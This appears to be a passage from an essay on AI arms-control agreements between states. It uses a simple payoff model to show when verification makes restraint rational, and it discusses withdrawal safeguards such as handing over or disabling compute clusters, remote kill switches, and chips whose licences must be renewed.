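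The best reply to the objection is that two governments may already want restraint and still be unable to agree, because each fears the other will cheat. Harack and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who would both gain by cooperating fail to do so. They also say that new ways of verifying missiles helped make the INF Treaty possible.

A small example shows how far this reply goes. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 10 and an open race at 4, and would get 0 if it held back while its rival cheated. If c is the chance that the rival cheats without being stopped, restraint is the better choice when

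10 × (1 − c) > 4

or when c is below 60%. A government that put the chance at 80% would refuse to sign, and inspections that brought it down to 30% would change its mind. But if the government valued an open race at 12, because it expected to win, it would refuse even if its rival were certain to comply.

A government's interests can also change after it signs. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the departing country would have to hand over its clusters and chip-making equipment or disable them under supervision. It could still face protective actions afterwards. They admit this would be hard to enforce, since North Korea left the NPT and accepted years of sanctions to keep its weapons. The stronger options they mention include switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, and chips that stop working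 unless several countries keep renewing their licences. With either option, a great power would lose more by leaving, but chips it had not declared would be unaffected.
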